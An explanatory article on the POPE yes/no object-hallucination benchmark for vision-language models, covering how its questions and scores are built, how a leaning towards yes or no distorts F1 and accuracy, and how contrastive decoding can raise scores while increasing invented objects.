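# Answer bias and prompt sensitivity in yes/no hallucination benchmarks

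## What is a polling-based hallucination benchmark, and how is it scored?

A polling-based hallucination benchmark tests whether an AI model claims to see objects that are not there. The tester gives the model a photograph, asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and marks the answers against a list of the objects in the photograph. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test of this type, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). Researchers often cite POPE scores as evidence that a new method reduces hallucination.

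POPE tests vision-language models, which are language models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) describe the usual design in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*. An image encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and a projection module maps those vectors into the space the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and question as one sequence and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

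Object hallucination means stating or implying that an object is in an image when it is not. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph that a captioning system described as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The photograph showed a woman and a phone but no bench. Because a bench is plausible in that scene, a reader who cannot see the photograph has no reason to doubt the caption. Rohrbach and colleagues note that many visually impaired people who rely on automatic captions would rather have a correct caption than a complete one.

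### How a model arrives at a word

Before generating each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose that after a yes/no question the logit for "Yes" is 2, the logit for "No" is 1, and all other logits are much lower. The probabilities are then about 73% for "Yes" and 27% for "No".

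Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, so in this example the model answers "Yes" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same model with the same picture answers "No" on roughly one run in four. Papers that report POPE scores differ in which method they use. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) used greedy decoding, while *Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used sampling by default.

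### Scoring a free description: CHAIR

The established measure before POPE was CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues proposed in 2018. The model writes a caption, and a program looks for objects in the caption that the image does not contain. CHAIR comes in two versions:

CHAIR per object = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

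CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Lower is better for both scores. The bench caption names three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), one of which is not in the picture, so it scores 0.33 per object. It scores 1 per caption because it contains at least one hallucination. Another system captioned the same picture "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored zero on both. CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, still rated the bench caption higher, by 0.87 to 0.54, so resemblance to human captions seems to be a poor guide to whether the objects are real.

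To count hallucinated objects in free text, Rohrbach and colleagues used COCO, a large photograph dataset in which annotators had labelled 80 categories of object, and counted only objects in those categories. A model that invents a candle is not penalised, because COCO has no candle category. Their program reduces each word to the singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds separately, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The list of real objects combines COCO's labels with the objects people mentioned in their own captions of the image, because using either source alone made the hallucination rates too high. For example, COCO labels dining tables, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables.

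CHAIR remains in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies both formulas to captions that models write in response to "Please help me describe the image in detail."

### Why Li and colleagues preferred to poll

Li and colleagues first ran CHAIR on five vision-language models and found that its scores were unstable under small changes in wording. They gave each model two instructions that mean nearly the same thing, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". The share of mPLUG-Owl's captions that contained a hallucinated object was 25.4% with the first instruction and 76.8% with the second. The ranking of models also changed. LLaVA hallucinated a slightly smaller share of the objects it mentioned than MultiModal-GPT did under the first instruction (10.5% against 11.1%), but a slightly larger share under the second (18.8% against 18.2%).

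Much of this comes from length. The average length of mPLUG-Owl's captions grew from 35.8 to 98.5 between the two instructions, and a longer caption has more room for mistakes. InstructBLIP, the model with the best CHAIR scores, also wrote the shortest captions. Li and colleagues interpreted this as instability in the metric. That criticism seems only partly fair, because if a model invents more objects when it writes more, a measure of invented objects should rise. But it does make CHAIR awkward for comparing models whose captions differ in length.

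Yes/no questions remove the problem of length, since every model answers the same questions about the same objects. They also remove the need for synonym lists, because the scoring program only has to find a "yes" or a "no". Li and colleagues expected the score to depend less on the wording of the prompt, and reported a small test in which it did. They also wanted a method that works on unlabelled images. A poll needs only a list of the objects in each image, which segmentation software can supply by dividing the image into regions and naming them.

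### How POPE builds its questions

Li and colleagues randomly selected 500 images from COCO's validation set, each with more than three labelled objects. For each image they wrote six questions from the template "Is there a/an [object] in the image?". Three are present-object questions, which name an object listed in the image's labels, so the correct answer is yes. The other three are absent-object questions, which each name one of COCO's 80 categories that is missing from the image's labels, and the correct answer is no.

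The absent objects are where the design gets interesting, because some absences are harder to recognise than others. Li and colleagues had looked at what four models invented in their captions and found that, in an average image, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects belonged to COCO's ten most frequent categories. Objects that often appear alongside those really in the picture were also common inventions. So they built POPE in three versions, or splits:

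- The random split draws three absent objects at random.
- The popular split takes the three most frequent objects in the dataset that the image lacks.
- The adversarial split ranks objects by how often they accompany the ones in the image, and takes the top three that are missing.

One image in the adversarial split shows a person with a snowboard and skis. Its present-object questions are about the person, the snowboard and the skis, and its absent-object questions are about a backpack, a car and a dog.

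Each split has six questions for each of 500 images, which makes 3,000 questions per split and 9,000 in all. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE*, a study of errors in POPE's labels, that the three splits use the same images and the same 1,500 present-object questions, and differ only in the absent-object ones. The 9,000 questions therefore contain at most 1,500 + 3 × 1,500 = 6,000 distinct pairs of image and object, and fewer if an image has the same absent object in more than one split.

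The overlap shows in the results for InternVL2.5-26B, an open-weight model. It correctly answers yes to 1,402 present-object questions on every split, while its false yes answers rise from 60 on random to 229 on popular and 361 on adversarial. The three splits are therefore not independent tests. If a change lets a model find 30 more of the present objects, its accuracy rises by one percentage point on each split, so gains in all three rows of a table can come from the same improvement.

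In some other results, the number of correct yes answers differs slightly between splits. Jayakumar and Thilak counted 1,191 on both the random and popular splits but 1,174 on the adversarial one, although greedy decoding should give the same answer to the same question. InstructBLIP shows the same pattern in the original paper, with 93.93% on random and popular and 93.33% on adversarial. The most likely explanation is that the wording differs slightly between files. At least one circulating copy of the adversarial questions misspells "image" as "imange" in a question about an umbrella, and a misprint like that could change a few answers if the other splits don't have it.

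Li and colleagues also built versions of POPE on two image-question datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA, using object lists from the segmentation tool SEEM. Each of the three sources has three splits of 3,000 questions, so the full set has 27,000, the same number that *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) gives for the benchmark as used there. Scores based on automatic labels are not interchangeable with scores based on human labels. When Li and colleagues applied SEEM to the COCO images as well, the adversarial score of the model MiniGPT-4 fell from 71.4 to 62.7, which they attributed to SEEM dividing scenes more finely than the human annotators had. The drop put MiniGPT-4 behind LLaVA, whose score barely changed (from 67.0 to 66.4). Papers that refer only to "POPE" usually mean the COCO version.

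### The scores, worked through once

Every POPE score is calculated from four counts. The counts below are from Jayakumar and Thilak's run of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a small open model that appears in a large share of POPE papers.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,174 | 326 | 1,500 |
| Object absent | 182 | 1,318 | 1,500 |

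The 1,174 correct yes answers are true positives, and the 1,318 correct no answers are true negatives. The 326 false negatives are objects that the model missed. The 182 false positives, where the model said yes to an object that is absent according to the labels, are the only kind of hallucination a poll can detect.

The hit rate, H, is the share of present-object questions that the model answers with yes, and the false-positive rate, F, is the same share for absent-object questions. Because POPE has equally many questions of each type, H and F determine the whole table and every other score.

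| Score | Meaning | From the counts | When half the correct answers are yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (hit rate) | yes answers among present-object questions | 1,174 / 1,500 = 78.3% | H |
| False-positive rate | yes answers among absent-object questions | 182 / 1,500 = 12.1% | F |
| Accuracy | correct answers among all questions | 2,492 / 3,000 = 83.1% | (1 + H − F) / 2 |
| Precision | correct answers among all yes answers | 1,174 / 1,356 = 86.6% | H / (H + F) |
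| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2,348 / 2,856 = 82.2% | 2H / (1 + H + F) |
| Yes-rate | yes answers among all questions | 1,356 / 3,000 = 45.2% | (H + F) / 2 |

The formulas in the right-hand column follow from the counts of each outcome. With *n* questions of each type, there are H*n* true positives, (1 − H)*n* false negatives, F*n* false positives and (1 − F)*n* true negatives. Accuracy is the number of correct answers, H*n* + (1 − F)*n*, divided by 2*n*. F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives. After *n* cancels, this is 2H / (2H + F + 1 − H), which simplifies to the form in the table.

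Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main measure and reported the yes-rate only "as a reference to analyze the model behaviors". Recall measures how often a model correctly answers the questions whose answer is yes, but they loosely describe precision this way and write that recall reflects how often it correctly answers the questions whose answer is no. The share of absent-object questions that a model gets right is 1 − F, which is neither precision nor recall. Their published evaluation script does not print this share, so anyone who wants to know how often a model invents an object has to calculate F.

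When half the correct answers are yes, accuracy A and yes-rate Y determine both recall, H = Y + A − ½, and the false-positive rate, F = Y − A + ½. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.73% and a yes-rate of 55.20% for InstructBLIP on the random split, so H is 93.93% and F is 16.47%. These values give an F1 of 89.29%. Both the recall and the F1 match their table.

The same arithmetic can be used to find reporting errors. For one decoding method on the random split, Chen, Sun and colleagues report a precision of 87.2%, a recall of 80.9% and an accuracy of 87.5%. With balanced questions, that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 84.5%. Their F1 of 83.9% is consistent with the precision and recall, so the accuracy is probably wrong. The three-point difference is larger than the total improvement reported in many papers.

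### What its makers conceded, and how researchers read it now

Li and colleagues acknowledged several limits of POPE. It tests only whether an object is present, and they left its number, attributes and position for later work. They warned that a better score does not mean a more capable model. Their own results support this, since MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA on the A-OKVQA version of POPE (72.5 to 66.6) but lost on the dataset's ordinary questions (38.7 to 50.5). They tested few models and used only part of each dataset, so the choice of images might have affected the results. Their program looked for the words "yes" and "no", which models sometimes leave out of their answers. They also noted that automatic labels might disagree with human ones. They did not list mistakes in COCO's human labels as a limitation, though the scoring depends on those labels.

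POPE was still widely adopted. In 2025 Neuhaus and Hein called it a standard benchmark for object hallucination, and it was part of the OpenVLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of vision-language models. It is still in use at the end of 2026. *SpecLook* (2026), which proposes a way to speed up AI agents that inspect images, reports accuracy on all three splits with both the original labels and Neuhaus and Hein's corrected ones.

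Accuracy on POPE is (1 + H − F) / 2, so it rises just as much when a model finds an object it used to miss as when it stops inventing one. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki nevertheless write that on POPE "higher accuracy means fewer hallucinations". They report that, on the popular split, their training method raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy to 92.40%, from 90.03% with ordinary fine-tuning, a net gain of 71 correct answers in 3,000. This entire gain could come from recognizing more of the objects that are present, with no fewer invented ones. Their table reports accuracy but not the yes-rate, which would show whether it did.

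## What does a leaning towards yes or no do to the score?

A model that answers yes to every POPE question gets 50% accuracy, because yes is the correct answer to half of them. Its hit rate H and false-positive rate F are both 1, so its F1 is 2 / (1 + 1 + 1), or 66.7%. A model that answers no to every question also gets 50% accuracy, but its F1 is zero because it has no true positives. A model that ignores the image and answers yes to a random share *p* of the questions gets 50% accuracy for any *p*, but its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*), which rises from 0 to 66.7% as *p* grows.

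F1 favours models that lean towards yes. Suppose the correct answer is yes for half of the questions, and a cautious model finds half of the present objects and never invents one. Its accuracy is 75%, but its F1 is 66.7%, the same as for a model that always answers yes.

F1 favours yes answers because its formula leaves out correct no answers. Changing one answer from no to yes adds 1 to the denominator (present-object questions plus yes answers) and, if the object is there, 2 to the numerator (twice the true positives). On average, the change raises F1 whenever the probability that the object is there exceeds half the current F1. That threshold is 44% for a model with an F1 of 88%, and about one in three for a model with an F1 near 66.7%. For accuracy the threshold is always 50%, so F1 favours yes slightly for strong models and much more for weak ones.

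Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 answered yes to almost every question. LLaVA answered yes to between 95% and 99% of the questions, depending on the split, and mPLUG-Owl to between 96% and 99%. MultiModal-GPT answered no to one of the 3,000 questions in the random split and to none in the other two, so its F1 on those two was exactly 66.67%. Without the yes-rates, the F1 scores of LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl, between 66.8% and 68.7%, might look like those of weak but working models.

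LLaVA could still tell at least some absent objects from present ones, although it hardly ever answered no. On the random split it answered no 139 times, and 136 of those answers were correct. If its answers had nothing to do with the image, about half of those 139 would have been wrong.

Visual question answering had a similar problem years earlier. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examined a dataset of questions that people had written about photographs. On questions beginning "Do you see a", answering yes every time scored 87%, without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image. Yes was the right answer to 98% of the questions that began "Is there a clock". The question writers could see the photographs and tended to ask about clocks when there was one. To fix this, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to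 pick one for which the same question had a different answer. The best existing model scored 60.4% on the old questions and 54.2% on the rebalanced ones. Because POPE has equal numbers of yes and no answers, always answering yes gives no advantage in accuracy, but it still does in F1.

### Discrimination and threshold

How often a model says an absent object is present depends on how well it tells present objects from absent ones and how much evidence it needs before it answers yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, measures these two factors separately. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies this distinction to hallucination, which may occur in the same system because it lacks knowledge or because it asserts too readily when uncertain.

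The theory treats each question as producing some amount of evidence that the object is present. Suppose that for absent objects this evidence follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that for present objects it follows a curve of the same shape with a higher mean, d′. The model answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold *t*. F is then the share of the first curve above *t*, and H is the share of the second. Let z be the function that turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then z(F) = −*t* and z(H) = d′ − *t*, which gives two measures:

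d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two means, and it is zero for a model that cannot tell present from absent. The second measure, c, is *t* − d′/2, which is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the means. A negative c means the model leans towards yes, and a positive c means it leans towards no.

In a vision-language model, a natural measure of the evidence for a "yes" answer is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". Greedy decoding puts the threshold where the two logits are equal. Adding a constant to the "Yes" logit on every question would move the threshold and change some answers, but it would not make the model better at telling whether an object, such as a chair, is in the image.

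Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, used these formulas to score a test in which models judged whether two photographs showed the same animal. They did so because accuracy on yes/no questions mixes a model's ability to tell the two cases apart with its bias towards one answer. Since z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1, they first applied a standard correction, adding 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each total number of questions. MultiModal-GPT's results need the same correction, after which its d′ is zero on the popular and adversarial splits.

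Neuhaus and Hein's published counts for 17 models, which use POPE's original labels, show how much the threshold can matter. They did not report d′ or c, but both can be calculated from H and F, assuming the two curves have equal variances. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO found 95.9% of the present objects, and PaliGemma-3B 77.3%.

| Split | Model | F1 | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 94.5% | 7.1% | 3.21 | −0.14 |
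| | PaliGemma-3B | 86.9% | 0.7% | 3.19 | +0.85 |
| Popular | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.3% | 21.3% | 2.54 | −0.47 |
| | PaliGemma-3B | 85.6% | 3.3% | 2.59 | +0.55 |
| Adversarial | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 83.5% | 33.7% | 2.16 | −0.66 |
| | PaliGemma-3B | 84.7% | 5.2% | 2.38 | +0.44 |
| Average counts | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8% | 20.7% | 2.56 | −0.46 |
| | PaliGemma-3B | 85.7% | 3.1% | 2.62 | +0.56 |

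On the average counts, the two models have nearly the same d′, but InternVL leans towards yes and PaliGemma towards no. InternVL hallucinates objects almost seven times as often as PaliGemma, yet its F1 is three points higher. On the random split, their F1 scores differ by 7.6 points, although their d′ values differ by only 0.02. With a neutral threshold (c = 0), either model would have an average F1 of about 90%, level with the best of the 17 models.

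Even c depends on the questions as well as the model. InternVL's c moves from −0.14 on the random split to −0.66 on the adversarial one, although the model and its threshold are the same. Its hit rate is the same on every split, but harder absent objects produce more evidence for a yes. This raises the halfway point between the two means, so the threshold is further below it.

The assumption of equal variances is also doubtful. Jayakumar and Thilak tried nine ways of correcting LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on the adversarial split. One of them, uniform suppression, presumably makes yes less likely by the same amount on every question. Precision rose from 86.6% to 92.2% and recall fell from 78.3% to 72.5%, as expected from a stricter threshold. But changing only the threshold should not affect d′, and the d′ calculated from these figures rose from 1.95 to 2.14. That would happen if the evidence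 varied more for present objects than for absent ones, in which case the formula inflates d′ for models with strict thresholds. PaliGemma has a stricter threshold than InternVL, so InternVL may actually be better at telling present objects from absent ones.

A safer comparison uses the model's probability of yes on each question instead of only its answer. Plotting H against F for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen present-object question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent-object question. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variances, a d′ of 2.6 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97, but AUC itself does not assume a particular distribution or depend on where the threshold sits. Computing it requires the model's probabilities, which published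 POPE tables leave out. F is still needed alongside AUC, because users get the model's answers at one particular threshold.

### How much of the yes-rate is bias?

The same model can lean towards no on one question set and towards yes on another. Researchers often read a yes-rate above 50% as yes-bias and one below 50% as no-bias, which is therefore too simple. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and found that it answered yes to 39.2% of the questions on the COCO random split but to 54.0% on the adversarial split of the GQA version.

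Accuracy was 87.1% on COCO random and 80.9% on GQA adversarial, with hit rates of 76.3% and 84.9%, so the false-positive rates were 2.1% and 23.1%. Harder absent objects account for much of the rise in false positives. They cannot explain the higher hit rate, so GQA's photographs and labels must also have played a part.

The yes-rate varies even when the model and the questions stay the same. Four papers report results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the COCO random split: the paper by Yin and colleagues, *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026), and *CAST* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing hallucination. The table gives each paper's results for the unmodified model, with H, F, d′ and c calculated from the published scores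 where necessary.

| Paper | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chodavarapu (444 questions) | 86.7% | 38.1% | 74.8% | 1.4% | 2.88 | +0.77 |
| Yin and colleagues | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| Chan and colleagues | 90.4% | 49.7% | 90.1% | 9.3% | 2.61 | +0.02 |
| *CAST* | 88.1% | 51.2% | 89.3% | 13.1% | 2.36 | −0.06 |

The false-positive rate differs more than ninefold between the first row and the last, and much of that gap seems to reflect a difference in threshold, probably caused by different prompts and readouts. The *CAST* run probably also sampled its answers, since it found 1,340 present objects on the random split and 1,360 on the popular split, even though the questions about present objects are the same on both splits. Sampling adds random errors, which would help to explain the low d′. The estimates of d′ are higher where the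 threshold is stricter, as we would expect if the evidence varied more for present objects than for absent ones.

The yes-rate also depends on discrimination. If c is −0.5, a model with a d′ of zero answers yes to 69% of the questions in a balanced poll, while a model with a d′ of 3 answers yes to 57%. Fewer of the second model's answers depend on its leaning, so its yes-rate stays closer to 50%.

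Many later vision-language models do not over-answer yes on COCO, although papers on hallucination often say that vision-language models do, as LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and MultiModal-GPT did in 2023. Of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested in 2025, 16 answered yes to fewer than half of the questions on the random split, as did 12 on the popular split and 8 on the adversarial one. PaliGemma-3B's yes-rate was between 39% and 41% on all three splits. Some of this apparent bias towards no comes from wrong labels, since a model lowers its yes-rate when it correctly answers no about an object wrongly labelled as present. But the wrong labels are the same for every model, and yes-rates on the adversarial split still ranged from 41% to 65%.

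Other kinds of question bring out a stronger leaning towards yes. Chan and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on Winoground, which pairs captions that use the same words in a different order. The model judged captions correct 95.4% of the time, although only half of them were. On HallusionBench, a mixed test that includes optical illusions and reasoning, it answered yes to 89.8% of questions, when yes was the right answer to 42.2%. On MME, where many questions ask the model to recognise a landmark, a film or a type of scene, it leaned towards no, answering yes to 42.3% of questions when yes was right for half. Its accuracy was 79.0% on MME but only 53.4% on Winoground, where it could barely tell correct captions from incorrect ones, so little kept its yes-rate near half.

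Some newer models also lean towards yes. In the animal-matching test by Rayeed and colleagues, c was negative for 17 of 18 open-weight models, including several from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. It became more negative as the pairs got harder.

### Where the leaning comes from

Most explanations start with the training data. *CAST* repeats one from earlier work, that developers fine-tune their models on instructions whose correct answers are mostly "yes". Developers could easily do this by accident, because people who can see a picture mostly ask about what is in it, as Goyal and colleagues found.

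*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) proposes the same cause for errors about optical illusions. Researchers altered pictures of well-known illusions so that the illusion no longer held, but models still said it did. The models were almost always right about the original pictures and did well below chance on the altered ones. The paper hypothesizes that this happens because training data contain many pictures of the standard illusions and few altered ones.

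A direct remedy for a leaning towards yes is to train on questions whose correct answer is no. LRV-Instruction, a training set from 2023, mixes ordinary instructions with negative ones, which refer to objects or details that are not in the image. The right proportion of negative examples is hard to know in advance, and too many could make the model lean towards no.

Other forms of training can also turn a leaning towards "yes" into a leaning towards "no". *VaPR* (2025) describes fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL that leaned towards "yes" on NaturalBench, a test that pairs similar images and questions. After further training on preferences between better and worse answers, the models answered "no" more often than "yes". The paper attributes the change to better perception and reasoning. A yes-rate cannot establish that, because raising the threshold for answering "yes"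 would have the same effect.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of POPE's creators, tested more directly whether models rely on what they learned about particular images in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*. They took 500 photographs from COCO's training set, which many models see during training, and covered one object in each with a black patch. Then they asked whether the object was there in the original and in the altered picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for 95.4% of the originals and 51.0% of the altered pictures. Ten of the eleven models had a yes-rate above 50%. The exception was Qwen2-VL-2B, at 47.1%, while the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B was at 65.2%.

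They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations to detect whether an object was present. The probes learned from ordinary pictures and were still right about 95% of the time or more on the altered ones, while the model's own yes and no probabilities gave the right answer 80.8% of the time. They concluded that the bias lies mainly in the last layer, which turns the activations into words. Fitting a probe also fits a threshold, so the result can also be described as the model having most of the information but applying the wrong threshold to it. The black patches make the result harder to generalise, because a patch with the shape and position of the missing object is an unusual form of absence, and the rest of the scene still suggests what it covers.

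Some of the leaning towards yes may come from the language model inside the vision-language model. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) suggests this, and reports a high yes-rate on POPE questions when the model gets no image. But uncertainty does not always produce a yes. When Yin and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the distorted images that one contrastive decoding method uses, its yes-rate on the COCO random split fell from 39.2% to 28.2%. With a distorted image, the model still has something to look at, and failing to find a chair in it is some reason to answer no.

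Chan and colleagues looked for a cause of the leaning towards yes in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. In models like LLaVA-1.5, a large share of the attention goes to tokens that come before the image and carry no information about it, such as the marker that opens the text and a fixed system message. Chan and colleagues took this attention away in the last 8 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers and divided it between the image and the question. The yes-rate on Winoground fell from 95.4% to 75.4%, and accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.9%. Removing the attention without redistributing it had almost no effect.

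On POPE, the same intervention lowered the yes-rate on every split, but accuracy improved clearly only on the adversarial split, from 82.2% to 85.1%. It fell slightly on the popular split and from 90.4% to 88.7% on the random split. A stricter threshold would have this effect. On the random split the threshold had been close to neutral, so making it stricter removed more correct yes answers than false ones. The estimates of d′ rose a little, from 1.94 to 2.12 on the adversarial split and from 2.61 to 2.70 on the random split, but changes that small could come from the formula's bias towards strict thresholds. The experiment shows that attention can change the yes-rate, but it is weaker evidence that misplaced attention caused the model's original leaning towards yes.

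### Fine-tuning that raised F1 and false positives together

An experiment from November 2026 shows how easily training for another purpose can shift the threshold. To teach LLaVA-1.5-7B to tell similar descriptions apart, Chodavarapu fine-tuned it on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the position, colour, number and parts of objects. Each question included two hard negatives, which are wrong answers chosen to be close to the right one, such as "left of" in place of "right of".

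In the first version of the training, about 97% of the positions that the loss function scored were image placeholders, so the model learned very little from the answers. On POPE's adversarial split, the yes-rate rose from 43.0% to 86.3%, averaged over three training runs that differed widely, and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 61.0%. Correcting the loss to score only the words of the answer raised the yes-rate from 43.0% to 61.7% and gave much more consistent results. The table compares the original model with the model after the corrected training.

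| Split | Yes-rate, before and after | F, before and after | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1% → 49.4% | 1.4% → 10.1% | 84.9% → 89.3% |
| Popular | 40.5% → 54.9% | 6.3% → 21.0% | 82.6% → 84.6% |
| Adversarial | 43.0% → 61.7% | 11.2% → 34.7% | 80.4% → 79.4% |

The false-positive rate at least tripled on every split, but F1 rose on two of the three. On the random split, the model invented about seven times as many objects as before, yet F1 rose by more than four points. The hit rate also rose, from 74.8% to 88.7%, and because the model had started with a strict threshold for saying yes, the extra correct answers raised F1 more than the false ones lowered it. The estimated d′ fell on all three splits, so nothing suggests that the model got better at telling present objects from absent ones. The test was small, with 444 questions per split, and Chodavarapu ran POPE on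 only one model, but a tripling on every split is too large to be due to chance.

The yes-rate more likely rose because every training question was about objects that were in the picture than because of the hard negatives. It still rose to 58.8% on the adversarial split when Chodavarapu trained the model only to produce the right answers, without the parts of the loss that compare them with wrong ones. The experiment had no comparison group trained on questions about absent objects, which would have tested this explanation.

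The leaning also appeared when Chodavarapu asked the models to choose between "true" and "false" as options A and B. The test used 1,218 statements about the position of objects, about half of them true. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B chose "true" for 74% of the statements when it was option A and for 98.5% when it was option B. After fine-tuning on sets that included questions about things other than position, it chose "true" for between 92% and 100% in either order. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a later model from the same family, instead favoured option A before any fine-tuning. It chose A for 79% of the statements when A meant "true" and for 85% when A meant "false". If A had always meant "true", this preference would have looked like a leaning towards "true".

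## Can a method raise the score without reducing hallucination?

A method can raise a model's accuracy on POPE while making the model invent more objects. The best-studied example is contrastive decoding, a family of methods that change how a model picks its words without retraining it. Researchers proposed these methods to reduce hallucination, and much of the evidence that they work comes from POPE scores.

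### How contrastive decoding works

The methods assume that a model hallucinates when its language habits outweigh the image. Shin (2026), in *BTS*, gives the example of a model that writes "fork" after "a plate with a knife and", whether or not the picture shows a fork. If that is the cause, a model that can barely see the picture should hallucinate more, and subtracting its output from the normal output should remove what comes from habit. For each token, the procedure is:

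1. Run the model on the image and the question, and record the logits.
2. Run the same model on a degraded version of the input, and record those logits too.
3. Combine the two: contrastive logit = (1 + α) × normal logit − α × degraded logit.
4. Discard every token whose probability in the normal run is less than β times that of the most likely token, and choose from the rest.

α sets the strength of the contrast and is usually 1, while β is usually 0.1. The last step, the plausibility rule, is needed because subtraction can promote nonsense tokens that happened to score very low in the degraded run.

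The three best-known versions differ in how they degrade the input. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, such as "you are a confused object detector". Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that received little attention in the model's early layers.

The answer to a yes/no question depends only on the margin, the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". If the margin is *m* in the normal run and *m′* in the degraded run, the contrastive margin is *m* + α(*m* − *m′*). Suppose *m* is −1, which gives "No" a probability of 73%, and noise in the image lowers the margin to −3. With α = 1, the contrastive margin is −1 + 2 = +1, and the answer becomes "Yes". The final answer therefore moves towards "Yes" when the degraded run leans further towards "No" than the normal run does.

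With β = 0.1, the plausibility rule discards an answer that is less than a tenth as likely as the other, so the contrast cannot reverse an answer to which the model gives a probability above 91%.

### More yes answers and more invented objects

Yin and colleagues applied VCD and SID to LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. They also built two sham methods that are not designed to reduce hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold for answering yes. The table gives their results on an easy split and a hard one, with the false-positive rate F calculated from accuracy and yes-rate.

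| Method | COCO random: accuracy | Yes-rate | F | GQA adversarial: accuracy | Yes-rate | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding alone | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.1% | 80.9% | 54.0% | 23.1% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 7.8% | 78.0% | 63.3% | 35.3% |
| SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 4.4% | 79.9% | 57.8% | 27.9% |
| Sham: added prompt | 87.6% | 40.2% | 2.6% | 80.5% | 55.9% | 25.4% |
| Sham: close calls to yes | 89.6% | 44.2% | 4.6% | 76.4% | 65.9% | 39.5% |

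On COCO random, VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points and nearly quadrupled the share of absent objects that the model claimed to see. Accuracy rose because the model had been answering no too often, and more of the extra yes answers were right than wrong. On GQA adversarial, the model already leaned slightly towards yes, so pushing it further in that direction lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. F rose with every method on both splits.

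The sham methods did about as well as the real ones. Across three models and the three COCO splits, changing close calls to "yes" was more accurate than VCD in all nine comparisons, and the added prompt was more accurate than SID in eight. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO random, the close-call rule correctly identified almost as many present objects as VCD (83.8% against 85.0%) and said "yes" to fewer absent ones.

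VCD pushes towards yes because the model answers no more often when the image is noisy, and subtracting that tendency adds yes answers. VCD's designers expected the noisy image to bring out hallucinations, but the noisy run on its own had a slightly lower false-positive rate than the normal run, at 1.5% against 2.1% on COCO random and 19.8% against 23.1% on GQA adversarial. (The published figures for SID's degraded run on COCO random cannot be right, since a yes-rate of 23.6% limits accuracy on a balanced poll to 73.6%, and the table gives 79.0%.)

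Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many uncut fruits a picture shows. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered four. As they added noise to the picture, the fruit became harder to detect and the answer fell to three, then two, then zero. The noise did not exaggerate the original error, so VCD had nothing useful to subtract, and the model still answered four.

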